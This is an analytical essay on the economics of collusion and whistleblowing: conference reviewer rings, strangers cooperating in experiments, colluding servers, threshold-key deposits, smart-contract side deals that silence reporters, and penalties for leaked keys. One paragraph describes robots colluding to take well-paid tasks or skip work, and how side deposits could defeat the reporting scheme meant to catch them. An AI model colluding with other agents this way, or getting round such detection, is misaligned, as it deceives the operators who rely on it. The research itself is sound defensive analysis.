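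Suppose the conference assigns reviewers partly at random, with a cap on the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. In the simulation, a cap of 35 percent lowered the success rate of the most sophisticated colluders from 67.3 to 31.1 percent. Loyal partners are then unlucky so often that k must be at least 6.19, but deterrence requires k to be at most 5.42, so no rule works. Random assignment was already known to make collusion less profitable, and Xing and Brian add that it also prevents colluders from finding out who kept the bargain.

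They recommend that conferences publish the cap, so that colluders know a miss does not prove betrayal. Keeping the cap secret might work as well, since colluders who overestimate their chances would mistake bad luck for betrayal and abandon loyal partners.

The model probably makes it too easy for colluders to police one another. It covers a partner who stops bidding for good, but not one who skips a single bid just after delivering a favour, when the count of misses is back at zero. Under a rule of three misses, skipping one bid saves the partner about 26 and reduces expected later gains by only about 8. The model also assumes that an author can recognise a partner who got the paper and reviewed it honestly. At conferences that keep reviewers anonymous, this partner could claim not to have been assigned the paper.

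### What the simulation found

Conferences do not publish reviewers' bids, so Xing and Brian measured the effects of collusion in a simulated conference with 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and an acceptance rate of 25 percent. A collusive bid raised a reviewer's chance of getting the partner's paper from 0.3 to 31 percent. Colluders who also manipulated the text matching, for example by listing only their publications closest to the partner's topic, had an 86 percent chance.

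When 5 percent of reviewers colluded in pairs, the acceptance rate of their papers rose from 25.0 to 28.2 percent. Groups of four gained the most, 4.8 percentage points. Larger groups gained less because their members competed for the three review slots on each paper. The most sophisticated colluders displaced 70 honest papers from the roughly 1,500 places at the conference. The average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, because the papers that got in and those they replaced were both close to the cut-off. A conference would therefore not notice the collusion in its overall statistics.

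None of the four detection methods that Xing and Brian tried worked well. The best of them flagged 26 percent of the most sophisticated colluders, which is above the 11 percent needed to end the deals. But more than four out of five of the reviewers it flagged were honest, so a conference could not punish people on that evidence alone. Forbidding pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers only lowered the success rate of simple collusive bids from 31 to 26 percent, and colluders can get around it by forming a ring of three. Random assignment more than halved the success rate of the most sophisticated colluders, and reviewers' papers still matched their expertise 96.8 percent as well as before.

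The 11 percent detection threshold depends strongly on the assumed penalty of five favourable reviews. In the simulation, pairs who hid their collusive bids among ordinary ones were assigned the partner's paper 27 percent of the time, and their chance of acceptance rose by 3.2 percentage points. Each inflated review therefore raised that chance by about 12 points, so five are worth only about 0.6 of an accepted paper. If authors who were caught lost three accepted papers, for example through a ban of several years, the threshold would fall to about 2 percent.

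### Punishing on behalf of the betrayed

Xing and Brian model two people who keep dealing with each other, and acknowledge that the group's memory enters only through δ. That memory may matter more than anything else in the model. Suppose a reviewer's patience alone gives a discount factor of 0.95, but the same two people have papers to trade at the next deadline only 30 percent of the time. Under private punishment, where only the cheated partner refuses to trade again, δ is 0.285, below the critical 0.38, and the deal fails. If all members refuse anyone who has cheated one of them, δ depends instead on the chance that the cheat will need any partner from the group. If that chance is 90 percent, δ is 0.855 and the deal holds.

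Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members, however rarely any two of them meet, if each person carries a label that changes systematically with how they behave. The label can be a reputation, a membership or a licence.

*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) explains why players would punish a cheat who has never harmed them. The logic is the same as for grim trigger. A player who meets a known cheat and expects the cheat to defect does better by defecting too, even with no interest in justice. The cheat has no reason to cooperate either, because everyone else will defect against them anyway. Punishers therefore lose nothing, provided that others do not mistake them for cheats.

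Honest players also need a reason to stay honest. If too many people are labeled as cheats, an honest player rarely meets anyone worth cooperating with and might as well cheat. One of Kandori's solutions is to remove the label after a fixed number of rounds.

Cooperation is possible even if nobody can identify the defectors. Suppose that anyone whose partner defects then defects against everybody from then on. One defection spreads through the population until it comes back to the person who started it. For this threat to work, a betrayed player must be willing to defect against their next partner, who is innocent, even though this speeds up a collapse that will hurt the betrayed player too.

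*Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) calculates when both conditions hold for 12 players who meet in new random pairs every round, with a δ of 0.9. The gain from defecting must be at most 70 percent of what a partner's cooperation is worth, or someone will defect first and start the collapse. It must also be at least 29 percent, or a betrayed player will prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 10, 0 and −5, defecting gains 5 and a partner's cooperation is worth 10. The ratio is 50 percent, which meets both conditions, so the threat of collapse can sustain cooperation.

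Players need more patience in larger populations, but the requirement grows only slowly because defection spreads quickly. The number of defectors almost doubles every round at first, so a single defection would reach half of 10,000 players in about 13 rounds. With the same payoffs, the critical δ is roughly 0.95 for 10,000 players, compared with 0.8 for 12 and 0.5 for two players who always meet.

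Glenn Ellison confirmed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) that spreading defection can sustain cooperation without extreme patience, and that a little noise need not destroy that cooperation. He also showed that all the players can use a public random signal, such as a lottery draw that everybody sees, to decide when to start cooperating again. The betrayed player loses less when the collapse is limited, which makes the threat easier to believe.

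Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* associates exclusion with small groups, whose members can observe one another accurately. It associates the spread of defection with large groups, where information is poorer. Online groups and public registers blur this division because they let thousands of strangers look up who has cheated.

### Strangers in the laboratory

These results show only that strangers can cooperate. Duffy and Ochs tested whether they do, using 344 students. The payoffs were 20, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which is equivalent to the game with payoffs 5, 10, 0 and −5 because each payoff is doubled and raised by 10. Each match continued with probability 0.9, and in theory full cooperation was possible even among strangers.

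Students who kept the same partner throughout a match cooperated in more than half of all rounds, and did so more often as they gained experience. Students who got a new anonymous partner every round started out similarly, with 43 percent cooperating in the first round, but they cooperated only 7.5 percent of the time over the whole session. Groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14, although the effects of a defection reach the defector sooner in a small group. When the researchers switched a group from fixed to changing partners, cooperation collapsed at once, and it recovered quickly after the opposite switch.

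Telling students about a new partner's past raised cooperation only a little. It stayed below 20 percent whether they learned the partner's last move or the average payoff in the partner's last pair. The last move is a poor guide to whether someone cheats, because a player who refuses to cooperate with a cheat makes the same move as a cheat.

Duffy and Ochs asked some of the students how many of the other 13 players would have to cooperate before they would do so too. Between half and four-fifths of each group named a number, typically eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. With that many defectors, a rule that spreads every defection soon spreads it to everybody.

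Duffy and Xie removed this fear by putting each student in a population with 11 computer players. The students knew that the computers would cooperate until they met a defection and then defect for the rest of the match. Each match continued with probability 0.75. Students who met one computer player per round cooperated 36.4 percent of the time, while those who met five at once cooperated 80.0 percent of the time. In theory, cooperation should hold only in the groups of six, where defection spreads faster.

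Larger groups cooperated less in the experiments of Boczoń and colleagues and of Martínez-Martínez and Normann, but players there had to guess what other people would do. Larger groups can therefore make punishment more effective and trust harder to establish. Duffy and Xie's result comes from only 22 students, and it is better evidence about how people respond to a known rule than about how groups of people behave.

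According to Duffy and Xie, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found in 2009 that cooperation among strangers can rise significantly when players can monitor one another's choices. In a later experiment with Maria Bigoni, they found that players in such groups follow very different strategies, which makes it hard for a group to rely on a single rule of punishment.

### If every server refuses a reporter

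The reward threshold for database servers falls as the number of servers grows because only the servers that a reporter has betrayed refuse to collude with it afterwards. But Gong and colleagues have servers file their reports with a contract on a public board, where users also post which servers they have chosen, so every server can find out who has reported. Gong and colleagues describe the servers' strategy as never again colluding with a player who "has reported collusion", which could mean any reporter, but their proof counts only the servers that the reporter betrayed.

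Setting q to 0 in their formula gives the threshold for a general boycott, which they do not calculate. The reward must exceed δ/(1−δ) × V, regardless of the number of servers. For a secret worth 100 and a δ of 0.99, that is 9,900. As before, the threshold is k/ℓ times as large if δ applies to every query that any user sends. The table compares the two kinds of punishment when each query goes to two servers.

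| Servers | Victims refuse, δ per own query | All refuse, δ per own query | Victims refuse, δ per query by any user | All refuse, δ per query by any user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 990 | 9,900 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 101 | 99 | 9,900 | 1.96 | 196 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 9,900 | 0.0002 | 1.98 |

Under a boycott, adding servers lowers the threshold only because each server then gets fewer queries. A reward of 1.98 is affordable, since practical fees allow rewards of up to 50. But that figure applies only to operators impatient enough to discount by 1 percent every time any user sends a query. For an operator with a δ of 0.95 per year whose server gets one query a day, the threshold would be about 710,000. It would fall below 50 only if the server received, on average, less than one query every 39 years.

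The servers have good reason to keep up such a boycott. In the sample solution with a penalty of 200 and a fee of 1, a server that colludes with a partner who then reports it gains 100, pays 200 and forfeits its fee, for a net loss of 101. In their proof, Gong and colleagues consider a server that reports at every opportunity, and assume that servers it has not yet betrayed will keep colluding with it. Any of those servers that read the board would expect this loss and refuse to collude.

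A reporter's promise to stay silent in future would not be believable, because if all the other servers refuse to collude with it, it has almost nothing to lose by betraying the one that accepts. Even without any loyalty to the others, each server therefore does best to refuse as long as it expects them to refuse, just as Kandori's players do best to defect against a known cheat.

A reporter might escape the boycott by leaving the service, recovering its deposit and returning under a new name, unless the others also refuse newcomers. The servers also have nothing to withhold until they have started colluding. With the sample payments, a server that considers only the current query must be at least 50 percent sure that its partner will stay silent before it colludes. Duffy and Ochs's students seldom developed that kind of trust in strangers, even when they could see a partner's last move.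 The boycott is therefore more dangerous for a service whose operators can talk to one another than for one whose operators are anonymous and have never colluded.

Gong and colleagues' low thresholds are therefore safe only if servers cannot identify reporters. The contract could publicly charge all the servers that received a query and secretly repay the one that reported. With two servers per query this would fail, because the server that did not report would know that the other one did. With three or more, each server that did not report would know only that one of the others had, and it might refuse to cooperate with any of them.

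## Colluders who can fine the one who reports

A boycott deprives a reporter only of future deals. Colluders who lock up money together can also take money the reporter already owns, and this threat works even among strangers who will never deal with each other again. Researchers have studied such deposits mainly in threshold cryptography, where a group guards a secret that some of its members could misuse.

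### Shares of a key

As in verifiable secret sharing, n parties hold shares of a key, and any t of them can use it together, for example to sign a payment or decrypt a message. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. When t is 2, a dealer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each party a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. For larger t, the dealer uses a curve that takes t points to determine.

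This protects the key against a thief who steals fewer than t shares, but not against t holders who agree to misuse it. Gong and colleagues point out that servers that jointly sign payments from a user's wallet could sign one that the user never approved. The parties can't be kept apart, because the system needs them to cooperate at other times. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) gives the example of a lottery in which the parties jointly sign a value that everybody knows in advance, and the signature determines the winning ticket. They should sign only after ticket sales close, because if they sign earlier, they can buy the winning ticket.

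### Paying the reporter from the others' deposits

Yakira and colleagues have each party pay a deposit into a smart contract. A party that submits evidence of collusion, such as the lottery signature before sales have closed, collects t−1 deposits. All the other parties, including innocent ones, lose theirs.

In their example, the lottery sells tickets for 1,000,000 in total. It has 250 parties, any 226 of whom can sign, and each deposits 10,000. Suppose two owners control 113 parties each. If they collude and stay silent, they can take at most 500,000 apiece. If one reports, it collects 225 deposits but loses those of its other 112 parties. Its net gain is 1,130,000, exactly what the other owner loses. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected gain is zero.

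| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 500,000, 500,000 | −1,130,000, 1,130,000 |
| **A reports** | 1,130,000, −1,130,000 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the owners could keep each other silent in two ways. If they ran such a lottery every month, and a report ended their collusion for good, they could sustain silence at a δ of about 0.56 or more. In a single lottery, each could put a little over 630,000 into a second contract that destroys the money if anybody reports. Reporting would then earn an owner less than the 500,000 from staying silent.

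Yakira and colleagues foresaw such side contracts and relied on their cost to deter them. They calculated that two owners could collude in this lottery only if each had invested at least 1,130,000, including side deposits. The lottery is therefore safe only if no two owners have that much to invest.

### What a reporter can prove

The existence of the lottery signature proves collusion, but collusion over a shared key is harder to prove. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) first considers a dealer who signs every share, so that anyone holding another party's signed share can prove that it was passed on. Colluders can get around this by removing the signature before passing the share on, or by using a joint computation that gives them the result they want without revealing the key or the other shares to anyone.

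Their solution makes recovering the key require an enormous number of hashes, which are scrambling operations that one machine can do quickly but a joint computation does very slowly. In practice, at least one colluder must then do this work alone, which gives that colluder proof against another. Even a dishonest dealer working with all the other parties cannot produce such proof against an honest party. The method does nothing against a single owner of t shares, because that owner has no accomplice to report.

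Customers can also hold proof of collusion. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) considers servers that jointly sign documents and must record every request in a public log. A customer who persuades them to sign a document without logging the request holds a valid signature that matches no entry, and can report the servers by proving this. But if the log entries reveal nothing about the requests, as in some systems for anonymous credentials, any entry could belong to any request, so nobody can show that a particular one is missing. The paper concludes that reporting is then impossible unless the system gives up some privacy.

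### Contracts among colluders

Both colluders and their opponents can use smart contracts. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) describe three moves in this contest in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*. A client sends the same calculation to two cloud companies and compares the answers, which is far cheaper than asking one company for a cryptographic proof. But the companies could avoid the work by agreeing on the same wrong answer.

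In the first contract, both clouds pay a deposit, and one that gives a wrong answer forfeits it to one that gives the right answer. The clouds respond with a secret contract, under which one cloud bribes the other and whichever departs from the agreed wrong answer forfeits a second deposit. If that deposit is large enough, collusion is profitable again. The client's third contract therefore lets one cloud keep its first deposit and collect a reward if it gives the agreed wrong answer but also reports the plan. That cloud keeps its second deposit too, because it gave the agreed answer. Each cloud now expects the other to report, so neither proposes collusion.

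The third contract succeeds because the clouds' contract checks only their answers. Kelkar and colleagues let colluders write any contract, including one whose payments depend on whether someone reports. They call this smart collusion and prove that no scheme for rewarding reporters can stop it if the colluders can lock up enough money.

Suppose that n parties must all collude, and that the official scheme takes a deposit S from each and pays reporters only out of these deposits. A reporter can collect at most nS but loses S for having colluded, so reporting gains at most (n−1)S. The colluders each put (n−1)S into a contract that destroys everybody's money if anyone reports. Reporting then gains nothing, so they all stay silent. With ten parties and official deposits of 200, side deposits of 1,800 each are enough.

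The result assumes that the parties care only about money, that the scheme's designer has to announce its rules first, and that the colluders' contract can detect whether anybody has reported. The contract doesn't need to identify the reporter, so the scheme fails even if reporters are anonymous. It also fails even if the evidence identifies every colluder. Paying reporters from outside funds would not help, since the colluders could always deposit more than the reward.

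Kelkar and colleagues point out that the contract can pay whoever triggers it, which can give people a reason to trigger it even though it destroys their own money.

### A small deposit against a large one

Real colluders have limited money, so it matters how much they need to deter reporting. Suppose that each of ten parties gains 100 from colluding, and the official deposit is slightly more than 100. If exactly one party reports, everybody loses their deposit and the reporter receives slightly more than 100. Silence is unstable because a lone reporter makes a tiny profit. After a report, at least one party has lost more than it gained, and that party would have refused to collude. But the profit from reporting is so small that colluders can defeat this scheme with a tiny side deposit.

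Kelkar and colleagues strengthen it by raising the deposit by γ and giving a lone reporter all the deposits. If two or more reports arrive, the contract destroys the deposits and pays nobody. When γ is 100, each party deposits slightly more than 200, and a lone reporter collects about 2,000, including its own deposit.

Suppose the colluders' contract holds a side deposit of at most 900 from each party. This cannot prevent a report, because the reporter gains 1,800. Once somebody reports, each of the other nine has gained 100 and lost a little more than 200, a net loss of just over 100. Compensating all nine would take slightly more than 900, which the reporter's side deposit cannot cover. At least one party therefore expects a loss and refuses to collude.

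If the side deposit is slightly more than 900, the colluders can appoint one member to report and use that member's deposit to guarantee the others their share of the reward. This resembles a price-fixing cartel whose members take turns reporting. In general, at least one colluder must lock up more than (t−1)γ, where t is the number of parties needed for collusion and γ is 100 throughout the table.

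| Parties needed to collude | Official deposit of each party | Side deposit that defeats the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | over 100 |
| 10 | 200 | over 900 |
| 100 | 200 | over 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 200 | over 99,900 |

A larger group is easier to deter because a reporter collects more deposits, and the colluders must hold enough money to stop a member from reporting and taking all the deposits. Colluders could also program a joint account to file the report automatically, so no member can back out. Kelkar and colleagues find that a slightly larger official deposit, about 211 for ten parties, restores the protection.

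The official deposits can still be expensive. To repay a robbed customer and reward the reporter, a wallet service needs deposits worth at least twice what the wallet holds, before adding γ. Ten parties who guard $1,000,000, and who must all take part to steal it, would need to deposit about $200,000 each. The service must also create the key without revealing it to the customer, who could otherwise frame the parties, just as a dishonest database user could frame servers.

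### What ends the bidding

In repeated collusion, a reporter loses the stake as well as any deposit. If collusion brings each member 5 a round at a δ of 0.99, the stake is 495. A deposit of 1,000 that a reporter forfeits raises the reward threshold from 495 to 1,495. If the outsider offers 1,600, the colluders can raise the deposit to 1,200, which puts the threshold at 1,695, and so on. The colluders have the advantage of moving last, and they get their deposits back if nobody reports. The outsider also pays nothing until somebody accepts the offer, but a reward paid from the other members' fines cannot exceed the total of those fines.

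The first limit is the capital that deposits tie up. The figures above assume that the deposit earns interest at the members' discount rate. Suppose instead that the contract holds idle cash, and that δ reflects only the members' preference for having money sooner. A deposit of 400 that a member renews every round then costs 4 a round in lost interest, out of a profit of 5. This reduces the value of the member's future collusion from 495 to 99. The deposit, which the member would recover next round if nobody reported, is worth 396. Together these are worth 495, the same as future collusion without a deposit, so the deposit does not raise the threshold. A deposit above 500 would cost more than collusion earns. Colluders therefore need an asset that keeps earning while the contract holds it. Borrowing the money is difficult because, as Kelkar and colleagues argue, an unsecured lender would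 bear the loss if somebody reported.

Anonymity weakens a contract that fines only the reporter. If the colluders have a one in ten chance of identifying the right member, a deposit of 1,000 adds only 100 to the threshold. But a contract that destroys everyone's deposit after any report works without identifying the reporter. Kelkar and colleagues prove that colluders who learn who reported can do no better than colluders who learn only the number of reports.

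But punishing everybody makes the members depend on one another. In the example with ten parties, a member who colludes to gain 100 risks a side deposit of 1,800 and an official deposit of 200. If anyone reports out of conscience, spite or carelessness, each of the others loses 2,000. Collusion is worth this risk only if the chance that one of the nine others reports is below 5 percent, so a member must be about 99.4 percent sure that each of them will stay silent. If only the official deposit were at risk, 93 percent would be enough. A larger side deposit therefore makes members less likely to report for the reward, but increases the colluders' losses if someone reports for another reason.

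The colluders' contract also needs proof that someone reported. When a smart contract pays the reward, anyone can see the payment. *Proof of Diligence* (2024), which studies reports among parties paid to check a blockchain system's calculations, notes that exposure lowers the other colluders' payoffs, so they can detect it even if they cannot identify the reporter. If an authority acts on a secret tip without revealing that it received one, there is less evidence to trigger the fine. No court would enforce an ordinary cartel's contract, and the cartel would have to trust somebody to hold the money.

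Finally, colluders want their side deposits back, and a member who has recovered one can report without losing it. Kelkar and colleagues use this to find a setting in which even rich colluders fail. Servers that run a permanent service can leave their official deposits in place for as long as they operate. A client who obtains one signature off the record keeps the proof against them, so the servers would have to hold the client's side deposit indefinitely. Few clients would accept that for a single signature. An official deposit slightly larger than each server's gain is then enough to deter collusion, provided that clients can report anonymously.

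A proposal for robots that work in groups relies on anonymity without this advantage. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that might collude by taking the best-paid tasks or skipping work. Each robot pays a deposit when it joins the group, and a robot that reports a plan to collude collects the deposits of the others involved. For the scheme to work, this reward must exceed the deposit that the colluders demand from one another plus anything else that a reporter loses. If the colluders divide 100 tasks with a profit of 1 each, the official deposit must be 50 to make reporting at least as good as silence when two robots collude. It must be only 5 when five do, because each earns less from colluding and could collect four deposits. Ring signatures, which prove that some member of a group signed a message without showing which one, hide the reporter's identity.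 In simulations and tests with real robots, groups under this scheme performed about as well as groups without collusion. But five colluding robots with official deposits of 50 could still silence one another by putting 200 each into a contract that destroys all their money after any report. The scheme also pays nothing for reports that arrive after the harm, so a robot cannot recover its side deposit first and then report for the reward.

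### Leaks that keep paying

All these schemes require the designer to know what collusion is worth, and a stolen key may keep working for years. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, calculate the penalty needed when it does. Their main example is the queue in which blockchain transactions wait for processing. Traders who see a large purchase in the queue can buy first and sell at a higher price. Some systems therefore encrypt the queue, and a committee decrypts each batch only after fixing the order of its transactions. If enough committee members sell their ability to decrypt, whoever buys it can read every later batch that uses the same key.

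In their model, a leak becomes public and ends the leakers' part in the system, so each coalition can leak only once and chooses only when to do it. The penalty deters the coalition exactly when it is at least as large as the discounted value of all the rounds that a single leak exposes, at whatever moment that value is highest. If each round is worth v and the key works for w rounds, the penalty must be at least

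v(1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(w−1)) = v(1 − δ^w)/(1 − δ).

The table shows the result for rounds worth $50,000 each.

| Rounds that one leak exposes | Penalty at δ = 0.95 | Penalty at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $185,000 | $197,000 |
| 20 | $642,000 | $910,000 |
| All later rounds | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

If every round has its own key, patience makes no difference, because a leaked key is worthless in later rounds. If the key never changes, no fixed penalty is enough for every δ, since the required penalty grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Replacing the key every few rounds is usually cheaper than raising the penalty. A charge for each exposed round also works for any δ, if it is at least as large as the round's value.

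The chance of being caught also matters. If leakers have a 40 percent chance of paying a $500,000 fine, the expected fine is $200,000. With δ = 0.95, that would deter a leak that exposes four rounds, but it is a fifth of what is needed to deter leaking a permanent key.

If a leak has the same total value however many members take part, the smallest group that can decrypt has the least to lose. Each member must therefore deposit the value of the leak divided by t, the size of that group. If leaking a permanent key is worth $1,000,000, each member must deposit $200,000 when any five can decrypt and $20,000 when it takes fifty. The deposit falls as t rises for the same reason that a firm's stake falls in a larger price-fixing cartel.

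Real systems don't always get the benefit of short-lived keys. Shutter, an encrypted queue, derives a new key for each period from shares of a longer-lived one. A group with enough shares to produce one period's key can produce all the others, so the penalty must cover every period until the longer-lived key changes. Lin and colleagues use earlier data on 196,691 attacks on Ethereum, in which traders placed their own transactions around a victim's. The median profit was $24 and the largest was $20,084. If one key served 32 blocks and each block offered the same profit, the penalty would have to be 32 times as large, about $770 for the median profit or $643,000 for the largest.

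Lin and colleagues treat the leaking coalition as a single player whose members share the gains and never betray one another. Side contracts therefore cannot undermine their result, but it still requires someone to discover the leak and identify the leakers. If the leakers are not identified and receive the replacement keys, they can leak again in every round, and changing the key no longer reduces the penalty needed.
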